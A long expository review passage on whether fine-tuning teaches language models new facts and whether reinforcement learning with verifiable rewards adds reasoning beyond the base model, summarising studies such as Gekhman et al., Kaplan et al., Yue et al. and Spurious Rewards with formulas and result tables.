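Other studies have also found that models can repeat a new fact long before they can use it. In *Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025), a model trained on individual facts with plain SFT could not answer questions that reversed a fact or combined two. With the facts in its prompt, the same model answered every reversed question and 95% of the two-step ones. It could therefore do the reasoning, but not with facts it had learned by SFT.

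Whether fine-tuning can add new facts depends partly on the form of the training data. *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge* (2026) compares ways of giving a model new knowledge for multi-step questions. Continued pretraining on plain text improved accuracy only marginally, while SFT on questions and answers gave the highest accuracy of the methods tested. Similarly, on Facts100, training the base model for three passes over the events as plain text raised its two-step score by only four points. Practice at answering such questions could account for some of SFT's advantage in both cases.

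*Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) describes training designed to make new facts usable. Each new fact appears in a background story. The model proposes related older facts, then generates questions that require both the new fact and the older ones. For "Flowers", the training data might include an article about the year in music and the question about the singer's father. This training substantially improved the performance of Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.1 70B on multi-step questions that depended on the new facts, without harming their recall of other facts. Fine-tuning can evidently teach facts in a usable form, but it requires training data written for that purpose, which ordinary alignment data isn't.

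### Sorting facts by what the model knows

In most tuning sets, nobody knows which facts are new to the model. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) checked this for every example. They asked Google's PaLM 2-S base model each short factual question using ten different prompts, each containing four sample questions and answers. For every prompt, they took one answer at a temperature of 0 and 16 random samples, for a total of 170 answers per question.

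| Category | Answers at temperature 0 | Random samples | Example question | Share of facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Always right | Any result | Who founded Science of Mind? | 24% |
| Maybe known | Sometimes right | Any result | What is the capital of Toledo District? | 23% |
| Weakly known | Never right | Sometimes right | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? | 17% |
| Unknown | Never right | Never right | Where is Benedict located? | 36% |

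The model may have stored some "unknown" facts but been unable to recall them. If there were many of these, fine-tuning on other facts should have helped it recall some. But whichever training data Gekhman and colleagues used, the tuned models never answered more than 3.2% of the unknown test questions correctly, so the model probably hadn't stored most of those facts.

The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than it fit the known ones. When half the training examples were known and half unknown, accuracy on new questions peaked after five to ten passes through the data. By then the model answered most of the known training examples correctly, but only a small fraction of the unknown ones. After 50 passes it answered all of them correctly, although Gekhman and colleagues say that models "struggle" to take in new facts through fine-tuning. The test questions covered different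 facts, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model could use the new facts for anything beyond answering the training questions.

Learning the unknown facts made the model worse at recalling others. Accuracy on the test questions fell from 43.0% at the peak to 38.8% after 50 passes. A formula fitted to many such runs describes the effect:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K is the share of the training set made up of known examples that the model has learned, and U is the same share for unknown examples. If half the examples are unknown and the model learns all of them, U is 0.5 and the calculated drop in accuracy is about 4.2 points, close to the measured drop. When the training set contained only unknown facts, accuracy on highly known facts fell from a peak of 95.6% to 55.8%.

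A model that had learned where unfamiliar places are also got worse at questions on other subjects, such as who founded a company. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that training on unknown facts teaches a model, in general, to give answers it has no basis for. When they replaced the training answers to unknown questions with "I don't know", the model declined to answer about 40% of the test questions and got 61.8% of the rest right, and longer training did not lower that accuracy.

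The choice of known facts used for fine-tuning also affected accuracy. A model tuned on "maybe known" facts correctly answered 69.9% of the test questions about "maybe known" facts, against 60.1% for a model tuned on "highly known" facts. The two models did equally well on questions about "highly known" facts. None of the training facts appeared in the test, so the improvement must have come from better recall. Gekhman and colleagues conclude that pretraining supplies most of a model's knowledge but that fine-tuning teaches more than style or format. They tested only one model, because classifying the facts took more than 15 million answers.

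### Why new facts damage old ones

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, repeated the experiment on two sizes of Qwen2.5 and on Llama 3.1 8B. They used 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts, and tested recall on known facts that they had left out of training. For the smallest model, with 1.5 billion weights, the results were:

| What training changed | New facts learned | Accuracy on known facts left out of training |
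|---|---|---|
| All weights, known facts only | None in the data | 95.8% |
| All weights, known and unknown facts | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Attention layers only, known and unknown facts | 1.0% | 93.1% |

Attention layers move information between positions in the text, while the layers between them process each position separately and appear to hold much of a model's factual knowledge. When Kaplan and colleagues trained only the attention layers, the model learned the required answer format but almost no new facts. This is the closest anyone has come to the kind of tuning the knowledge claim describes. But it required freezing most of the model, and ordinary SFT on the same data taught the model nearly all the new facts.

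They also found a way to teach the facts with much less damage. They trained the model for one pass on known facts, saved a frozen copy, and then penalised the model for moving away from the copy's token distributions as it learned the unknown facts:

loss = prediction error on the new examples + λ × divergence from the frozen copy

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty. With the penalty, recall fell by 2 points instead of about 15, and the model learned almost as many new facts as before. This method is a form of self-distillation, in which a model learns partly from its own outputs. *Disentangling Self-Distillation* (2026) reports a similar trade-off when models learn new tasks rather than new facts. Plain SFT usually gained the most accuracy on the new task, but most forms of self-distillation preserved more of the model's earlier ability for the same gain.

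To find the cause of the damage, Kaplan and colleagues taught the model invented facts, some about names that resemble real places ("Bergadena is in Greece") and others about random identifiers ("Loc_fcfb46ee is in Greece"). The model learned up to a million of either kind perfectly. Learning a million facts about place-like names lowered its recall of real facts by 39 points, while learning a million about random identifiers lowered it by no more than 4. The model therefore had not run out of capacity, and if it had picked up a general habit of answering without basis, recall should have dropped sharply in both cases.

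They explain the difference with a simple model of memory. Suppose the network represents each place by a list of numbers k, and each possible answer by a list u. A table of weights W connects them, so the score for answer y when the question is about place x is:

score = u_y · (W k_x)

One training step on "Bergadena is in Greece" changes W. The score for Greece when the question is about Milan then changes by:

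η × [u_Greece · (u_Greece − ū)] × (k_Bergadena · k_Milan)

The learning rate η sets the size of the step, and ū is the average of the answer lists, weighted by the model's current predictions. The last factor measures how similarly the model represents the two places. If the representations are similar, training on Bergadena also shifts the model's prediction for Milan towards Greece, whereas unrelated representations leave it almost unchanged. After enough of these shifts, Greece can overtake Italy. As Kaplan and colleagues made the invented names more like real ones, the loss of recall after 10,000 facts rose from 2.1 points to 10.3.

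This explanation fits the invented facts better than Gekhman and colleagues' does, but it doesn't obviously explain why learning about places should harm answers about founders. Both causes could be at work. Either way, the experiment shows that fine-tuning can store new associations, because the pretraining data could not have included Bergadena's location.

### Recall after ordinary tuning

Developers don't usually tune assistants on thousands of obscure facts. In *How Far Can Camels Go?*, Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023) measured the effect of ordinary tuning. They tuned the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA separately on twelve instruction datasets and compared each version's MMLU score with the untuned model's.

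The untuned model scored 42.3%. After tuning on Self-Instruct, a set of about 82,000 examples written by the original GPT-3, it scored 30.4%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Its scores on reasoning and coding also fell, with coding dropping from 28.6% to 12.5%, so the lower score doesn't show that the model lost most of what it knew. Poor training data may have damaged its ability to answer tests in general.

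The other eleven datasets all raised the MMLU score, by between 0.2 and 8.3 points. These gains aren't good evidence that the models learned new facts either. Wang and colleagues put no sample questions in the prompt, which puts an untuned model at a disadvantage, and some of the gain could come from learning how to answer. Training on conversations with ChatGPT produced one of the larger gains, raising the score to 49.3%, but Gudibande and colleagues' imitation models became no more factual after training on similar conversations.

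More fine-tuning can also worsen recall. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, found that models tuned on 1,920 examples did up to 14% worse on factual questions than models tuned on 240. Up to 90% of the weight changes did not improve the models' knowledge, and undoing them sometimes raised the scores.

Kaplan and colleagues found that recall rose and then fell during ordinary instruction tuning. They tuned the small Qwen model on 15,000 Alpaca examples and tested it on facts it could recall before tuning.

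| Training | Preferred on AlpacaEval | Accuracy on known facts at the end |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.8% | 82.0% |
| Ordinary SFT | 50.5% | 79.5% |
| Self-distillation | 52.3% | 85.2% |
| Attention layers only | 47.2% | 86.0% |

Accuracy on known facts peaked at 86.9% in these runs, well above the untuned model's 82.0%. The early improvement probably came from learning how to answer, but further ordinary SFT erased it and left accuracy slightly below the untuned model's. Training only the attention layers produced about 70% of ordinary SFT's gain in preference, even though the earlier experiment suggests that such training adds almost no facts. So most of that gain did not depend on new knowledge, as the hypothesis predicts.

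### Facts inside base and tuned models

If alignment leaves a model's knowledge alone, the tuned model should hold its facts in the same places as the base model. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, checked this in Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B using a method called causal tracing:

1. Give the model a true statement, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and record its internal numbers at every layer and token.
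2. Give it a false one that differs only in its subject, such as "The city of Seattle is in France".
3. Run the false statement again, but replace the numbers at one layer and token with those from the true one.
4. Measure how far this moves the model's verdict from "false" towards "true".

A large shift means that the replaced numbers carried information about where the city is. Repeating this at every position gives a map of where the model handles the fact. The maps for base Llama and its two tuned versions had correlations between 0.979 and 0.998 across seven sets of statements, including one from the data used to tune one of the models.

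Du and colleagues then copied activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text, between the base and tuned models. Activations from the base model almost always worked in the tuned model, but those from the tuned model often failed in the base model. Du and colleagues conclude that post-training keeps the original representations of facts and also develops new ones.

Similarly, they found that tuning changed how the model represents refusal much more than how it represents truth. A simple classifier trained to separate true statements from false ones inside the base model worked about as well inside the tuned models. But adding the base model's internal pattern linked to refusal to Meta's tuned version made it refuse only 8% of harmless requests, whereas adding the tuned version's own pattern made it refuse all of them.

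This supports the view that alignment changes what a model does more than what it knows, but the maps are coarse. Du and colleagues set the weaker half of the range to zero before comparing them, so the correlations mostly show that the strongest effects occur in the same places. The statements also covered simple facts that a base model would probably already know, such as which country a city is in. Fine-tuning could leave those facts where they were and still add new ones. The new representations don't show that it did, because they could be new ways of encoding old facts.

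### What the knowledge claim can and can't rule out

Zhou and colleagues' claim is probably close to right for ordinary alignment. General instruction data contains few facts that the model lacks, and most of them appear only once. The model learns such facts slowly, so it will have learned few of them if the developer stops training when performance peaks. This fits the Tülu models, whose factual recall barely changed after SFT.

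Fine-tuning can still add facts. Using SFT, the same method used to train LIMA, the small Qwen model learned a million invented facts, and Llama 3 8B learned enough recent news to answer questions it had not seen in training. Whether SFT adds knowledge therefore depends on what the examples contain and how long the training lasts. A company that tunes an assistant on its product manuals for long enough should expect it to learn some of their contents, but should also check what it can no longer recall.

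## Whether reinforcement learning adds reasoning the base model lacks

Fine-tuning can add facts when the training examples contain them, but a model might get better at reasoning through practice, without being shown how. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is a harder test of the capability claim than chat tuning. A chat model's ratings can rise because its style is more pleasing, but RLVR raises scores in mathematics and code, where a program checks every answer. A model trained on worked solutions, as in *LIMO* and *s1*, may copy the methods in them. In RLVR the model writes all the solutions itself, and the training program only marks them right or wrong. If the model then solves problems that its base model never could, that would be evidence against the capability claim.

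The token-swapping experiment in *Sparse but Critical* suggested that RLVR mostly steers a base model towards reasoning it can already do, but the experiment didn't measure how often the base model reasons that way without RLVR.

### Counting successes over many attempts

The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers to a problem is correct, averaged over the problems in a test. This is ordinary accuracy when k = 1, and when k is large it estimates the share of problems a model can solve at all.

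Sampling exactly k answers gives a noisy estimate. Researchers instead sample a larger number, n, count the correct answers, c, and work out how often a random choice of k from those n would include a correct one:

pass@k = average over problems of [1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)]

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n, so the fraction is the share of choices that contain only wrong answers. Suppose 2 of 10 answers are correct. There are 252 ways to choose five of the ten, and 56 of them contain only wrong answers, so pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or 78%.

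The choice of k can reverse a comparison. For example, a base model might have a 2% chance of solving each problem in a test on each attempt. Its pass@1 is 2%, but its pass@256 is 1 − 0.98^256, or about 99%. A tuned version might always solve 60% of the problems and never solve the rest, so it scores 60% at any k. With one attempt the tuned model is 30 times as accurate, but from 46 attempts onwards the base model is ahead. Someone who saw only one of these comparisons could conclude either that training had taught the model a great deal (from pass@1) or that it had left the model unable to solve about 40% of the problems (from pass@256).

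### Where base models catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared Llama 3.1 8B and several Qwen2.5 base models with versions that other groups had trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). They sampled up to 1,024 answers per problem and counted a problem as solved if any answer was correct. The RLVR versions solved more problems with one attempt at each, but the base models caught up within tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On the Minerva mathematics test, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its RLVR version when both had 128 attempts at each.

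Results on individual problems are more informative than the averages. On the 2024 AIME exam, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The RLVR version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. Coding results were similar, although the starting model was already an assistant. In one block of 51 programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and its RLVR version solved 20, including one that the starting model had missed.

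Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others.

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

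In the first 150 steps, accuracy rose by about the same amount on the training problems and on new ones. Over the next 300 steps, it rose another 16 points on the training problems but only 3 on the new ones, so the later training mostly fitted the model to problems it had practised. Meanwhile, pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, fell steadily.

Yue and colleagues' results give good reason to think that RLVR added little to the range of problems the model could solve. The fall in pass@256 is weaker evidence that RLVR always shrinks that range, because one of the six reinforcement learning algorithms they tried, Reinforce++, scored about half a point above the base model at k = 256 on all three sets of problems. Differences this small could be noise.

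*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) calls the reversal "pass@k inversion" and sorts problems by how often the base model solves them. Training can make correct solutions even rarer on problems the base model solves occasionally, but it cannot lower the success rate on problems the base model never solves. Less varied answers are part of the cause, but probably not all of it. When Yue and colleagues raised the RLVR model's temperature until its output was as varied as the base model's, its pass@k improved slightly but remained below the base model's.

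By contrast, a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B that DeepSeek had trained on reasoning written by its stronger R1 model did much better than the base model at every k Yue and colleagues tested. They conclude that such training can teach a model new ways of reasoning. If so, the capability claim fails for SFT on a large set of expert solutions, even if it holds for RLVR.

### Better answers without training

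If RLVR only makes a model's likelier answers more likely still, a different way of sampling from the base model should have much the same effect. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tested this by raising the probability of each whole answer to a power, α, and rescaling so that the results add up to 1:

new probability of answer x ∝ p(x)^α

They mostly used α = 4. Suppose a model has three possible answers to a problem. One begins with "So" and has a probability of 40%, and two begin with "But" and have 30% each. Raising these to the fourth power gives 0.0256, 0.0081 and 0.0081. When these are rescaled to add up to 1, the "So" answer has a probability of 61%.

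Lowering the temperature instead sharpens the probabilities one token at a time, which can favour the opposite choice. The first token is "But" 60% of the time and "So" 40%. Sharpening by the same power raises "But" to about 84%, so the most probable answer, which starts with "So", becomes less likely than before. Sampling from whole answers also takes into account how probable the text after each first token is.

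No one can list every possible answer, so Karan and Du used an approximation:

1. The base model writes the next stretch of an answer, 192 tokens long.
2. The program picks a random point in the text so far, and the model rewrites everything after it.
3. The program compares the probabilities that the base model gives to the two versions. It tends to keep the more probable one but sometimes keeps the other.
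4. After ten rewrites, the model moves on to the next stretch.

This does not use the correct answer. The table compares the method with RLVR on mathematics problems. HumanEval is a programming test, and GPQA covers science.

| Model | Method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
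| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Karan and Du's method | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RLVR | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Ordinary sampling | 49.8% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Low temperature | 62.8% | 52.4% | 30.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Karan and Du's method | 70.6% | 62.2% | 31.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | RLVR | 74.0% | 56.1% | 35.4% |

In mathematics, sampling recovered most of the gain from RLVR. In programming, it outperformed RLVR, perhaps because the RLVR models had been trained only on mathematics. For the specialised model, lowering the temperature alone produced two-thirds of the RLVR gain on MATH500. Much of the apparent improvement in reasoning in such comparisons evidently comes from less randomness.

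The sampling method uses about nine times as many tokens per answer, which is a drawback for developers. But it needs no new weights, and it gives clearer evidence about the base model than a high pass@k does, because it selects answers using the base model's own probabilities, whereas pass@k requires someone who knows the right answer to pick it out of 256 attempts. Karan and Du also found that their method kept the base model's range, matching its pass@k on MATH500 at large k, while the RLVR model's pass@k levelled off.

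Morris and colleagues, who raised a Qwen assistant's arithmetic score by training 13 parameters, give a reason to expect RLVR to add little. The only outside information the model receives is the reward, which carries at most one bit per attempt if it marks answers right or wrong. Over three passes through 7,500 problems, with four attempts at each, the total is at most 90,000 bits, or about 11 kilobytes, and most attempts probably carried much less than one bit. They suggest that the model already had the knowledge and only had to change its style, for example by writing longer answers.

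A model can still gain a lot of skill from a training signal that carries little information. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero started without human games and learned Go from the results of games against itself. Each result carried very little information, but over enough games the program became far stronger than when it started.

### Lucky answers and rare ones

A base model can do well at large k by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would have a 64% chance of finding the right answer at least once in 1,024 tries.

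To check whether the models were guessing correctly by luck, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that the models solved less than 5% of the time. On GSM8K, the base model had 25 such problems, and it had at least one sound solution to 24 of them. For AIME, they first removed problems that the model could sometimes answer without any reasoning, which left 18 of the 30. The base model rarely solved seven of these. One was ambiguous, and five of the other six had a sound solution. The RLVR model had a sound solution to four of its six rarely solved problems. Luck therefore doesn't explain most of the base model's successes, although the AIME check covers only a handful of problems. The coding results also support this conclusion, since a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by chance.

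Even if every rare success is genuine, people disagree about whether it counts as an ability. Yue and colleagues treat a problem as within a model's reach if the model solves it at least once in k attempts. They acknowledge that random typing would also produce a correct proof if k were astronomically large, but reply that a few hundred or a thousand attempts is realistic. That limit rules out random typing, but the boundary of a model's ability still depends on how many samples a researcher can run.

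The definition also leaves out the work of telling right answers from wrong ones. Picking one answer out of 1,024 takes ten bits, the equivalent of ten yes-or-no questions. Without a general rule that leads to the right answers, a thousand problems would take 10,000 bits, more than twice the length of the program that got Olmo 3 to 72% on school word problems. RLVR finds something like a general rule. In Yue and colleagues' own run, it raised accuracy on problems the model had not trained on from 10% to 28%, without anyone picking out the right answers.

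Reliability matters even more when a task has many steps. Suppose a model gets each step of a 20-step task right 60% of the time. It will complete the task about four times in 100,000, and even 256 attempts give it only a 1% chance. If training raises its accuracy on each step to 99%, it will complete the task 82% of the time. Both measurements are correct, but testing single steps would suggest that RLVR sharpened an existing ability, while testing the whole task would suggest that it created a new one.

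### Building new skills out of old ones

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in a post, *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, that models learn new skills in reinforcement learning by combining skills they already have. In their test, a model has to predict what a transformation does to a string of text. Suppose, for example, that a model knows one function that reverses a word and another that doubles each letter, so it can turn "cat" into "tac" or "ccaatt". A composed problem asks for the first and then the second, which gives "ttaacc". Yuan and colleagues report that reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine functions like these when it already knows each of them.

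With invented functions, a researcher can control what the model knew beforehand, which is impossible with competition mathematics. A supporter of the hypothesis can answer that the model already had all the parts of the skill, but by that standard hardly any skill is new, since a mathematician's proof is also made of steps that others could follow.

Later work found that the result depends on what the model has learned before reinforcement learning. In *Select and Improve* (2026), each problem is a chain of small calculations in a finite field, where numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock. If they wrap round at 7, for instance, the first part might be to find 3x + 2 when x is 4. That gives 14, which wraps round to 0. The second part might be to find the y that makes 2y + 1 equal to that result, and the answer is 3. One model had seen two-part chains during SFT, and reinforcement learning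 on chains of three to five parts improved it substantially. Another had learned the individual calculations but had never seen a chain, and the same training did not improve it at all.

*Select and Improve* acknowledges the tension with Yuan and colleagues' result and suggests that some examples of combining skills may be essential, at least for its own task. On this evidence, reinforcement learning can help a model that already combines skills do so on longer problems, but may not get it to start combining them. The model started doing so during SFT, which is also post-training, so even the negative result doesn't support the idea that everything came from pretraining.

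Results on mathematics are mixed too. In *OMEGA* (2025), models trained separately on two skills often scored more than 69% on each, but the gains did not reliably carry over to problems that needed both. On problems that needed a new kind of strategy, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) suggests that this is partly due to the choice of training problems. Training on combined tasks also improved the individual skills, but training on individual skills may not be enough for combined tasks. Someone who trains a model only on separate skills may therefore underestimate what reinforcement learning can do.

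### Problems with no successes to reward

The hardest cases for reinforcement learning are problems that the starting model never solves, and the reason lies in the arithmetic of training. Many of these studies use an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes a group of answers to one problem, and each gets a reward, r, of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The program then calculates each answer's advantage, which determines how strongly training raises or lowers its probability:

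A = (r − mean reward in the group) / standard deviation of the rewards in the group

If two of eight answers are right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer then gets an advantage of +1.73, and each wrong answer gets −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so the group has no effect on the model.

Exploration during reinforcement learning doesn't easily lead a model to reasoning that its base model lacks. Yue and colleagues point out that a language model has vastly more possible moves than a Go program. Most random sequences of tokens are nonsense, so the model relies on its pretraining to find answers worth trying, and it rarely tries one that pretraining made improbable.

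*POPE* (2026) defines a problem as hard if the model's pass@k is close to zero even at large k. Its experiments with Qwen3-4B-Instruct allowed up to 128 attempts of up to 32,000 tokens each. The paper describes a feedback loop in ordinary reinforcement learning, in which the model keeps sharpening its answers to easy problems but stops learning on hard ones.

*Physical regime changes expose formula misuse in large language models* (2026) reports a similar limit in physics. Its problems test whether a model notices that a familiar formula no longer applies, such as the drag law for a slowly sinking grain of sand when the object is a fast-falling stone. Reinforcement learning on 190 problems improved Qwen3-8B on other problems too, but it rarely repaired the types of error that the model had never avoided in 64 attempts. Changing the reward or training longer didn't change this limit, and in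 one comparison the number of types with no success in 64 attempts rose from six to seven. All three starting models failed on three of the 69 types. These models weren't necessarily raw base models, so the limit applies to what this round of training could add to any earlier training.

Still, a model that fails a problem in all of 64 or 128 attempts may be able to solve it. Suppose its chance of success is one in 10,000. Its pass@256 is then 2.5%, so most researchers who sampled 256 attempts would record a failure. But about one in 1,250 groups of eight attempts will contain a success, so a training run with 100,000 such groups will have about 80 that do. Whether that is enough for the model to learn depends on how well it generalises from each success.

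*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) argues that whether reinforcement learning adds a new behaviour depends on how many training groups include a success from that behaviour. In its experiments, a model in a small artificial world had to switch to a new action after its own attempts failed. When training was likely to include enough groups in which the new action succeeded, the model learned it and applied it across the world's different rules. Below a threshold, the model kept to its old behaviour. If larger models work the same way, reinforcement learning can either sharpen existing behaviour or discover new behaviour, depending on the length of training and the chance of an early success. However, the study covers only one type of decision and one family of algorithms, and its formula failed to predict results for new model sizes.

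There is little evidence from longer training on real problems. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 school word problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The original model solved all 29 within 64 attempts, but this was an easy test because it already got them right 23.5% of the time on average. The paper nevertheless concludes that sustained training can modestly improve reasoning if a model has room to improve, while short training mostly stabilises formats that bring out what it already knows. But in Yue and colleagues' run, tripling the number of steps narrowed the model's range. They used only 2,000 training problems, and they leave open whether larger-scale training would eventually let a model surpass its base.

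### What Qwen had already learned

Most of these experiments used Qwen models, which respond unusually to reinforcement learning. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards that had little or nothing to do with correct answers. Random rewards raised its MATH500 score by 21.4 points, rewarding the expected format raised it by 13.8, and rewarding answers that matched an incorrect solution raised it by 24.1. Rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1.

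A random reward contains no information about mathematics, so those 21 points must have come from something the model could already do. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a post by the same researchers, reports that an irrelevant prompt raised the model's score by 19.4 points over the default Qwen prompt without any training. It also reports that gains from spurious rewards don't carry over to other families of models.

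The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* traces the gains from random rewards to clipping, a part of GRPO that limits how far an update can change a token's probability. Suppose the limits are 0.8 and 1.2 times the old value. A token at 90% can fall to the lower limit of 72%, but it can never reach the upper limit of 108%. Random rewards push the token up and down equally often, but clipping cuts off some of the downward pushes and none of the upward ones. Over many updates, the model does more of what it already tended to do, and its score rises if those tendencies suit mathematics.

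Others suspect that Qwen was trained on the test questions. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that contaminated data make many reinforcement learning results unreliable, and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) claims that spurious rewards activate memorised answers. For its internal tests, the second paper treats any question that goes from wrong to right during training as leaked, which partly assumes what it sets out to show. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) uses training data that don't appear among the listed sources for Qwen2.5-Math. It argues that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's answers are, an explanation that doesn't depend on leaks. The two explanations are compatible, since a model whose answers become less varied could recall leaked ones more often as a result.

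A rise in a Qwen model's score after RLVR is poor evidence that the reward taught it anything, unless a control run with random rewards does much worse. The physics study included such a control. This problem affects Yue and colleagues' comparisons less, because they also tested Llama and found the same crossover.

Qwen2.5's pretraining data includes machine-written mathematics, which also makes it harder to credit pretraining for the model's reasoning ability. The sharpening studies show that this ability came before reinforcement learning, but not that it came from training on ordinary text.

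To separate the effects of the training stages, researchers have to control all of them. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025), from Carnegie Mellon University, does this. With the same total computation, mid-training followed by reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems outside the training distribution. Models could apply their reasoning to unusual contexts only if pretraining had included a small but sufficient number of examples of those contexts. This fits how GRPO works, since a little earlier exposure can raise the chance of a correct answer from zero to a small value that reinforcement learning can then increase. It also means that the same reinforcement learning could appear either to sharpen existing abilities or to add new ones, depending on what went into the stage before it.

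### From small open models to frontier systems

The evidence comes mostly from models with between 1.5 billion and 32 billion parameters, trained mostly on short mathematics problems, often for a few hundred training steps. Frontier developers train far larger models for far longer, on tasks that include writing software and using tools over many steps. Yue and colleagues restrict their conclusion to "current" methods and name larger-scale training and repeated interaction with an environment as possible ways past the limit.

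Some of the findings from small models probably carry over to larger ones. GRPO learns nothing from a group of answers that all fail, whatever the model's size. But a larger model is likely to succeed at least occasionally on more problems, so more of its groups will contain a success to reinforce. Reinforcement learning may therefore improve large models much further before they reach the limits found in small ones. Improvements in reliability can also compound more over long tasks.

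*Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) notes that models trained with RLVR now produce results beyond established human knowledge, including a new procedure for multiplying matrices and solutions to several previously unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. These results show that such systems do more than repeat solutions from their training data, but not whether the ability came from reinforcement learning or was already in the base model. A base model might have produced the same solution once in a million attempts, and a system that generates and checks many candidates could find it even if reinforcement learning only made good candidates more common.

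To decide between these possibilities, researchers would need a frontier model's base checkpoint, the checkpoint after reinforcement learning, and enough compute to sample many thousands of long answers from both. Only the developers of the leading closed models have all three for those models.
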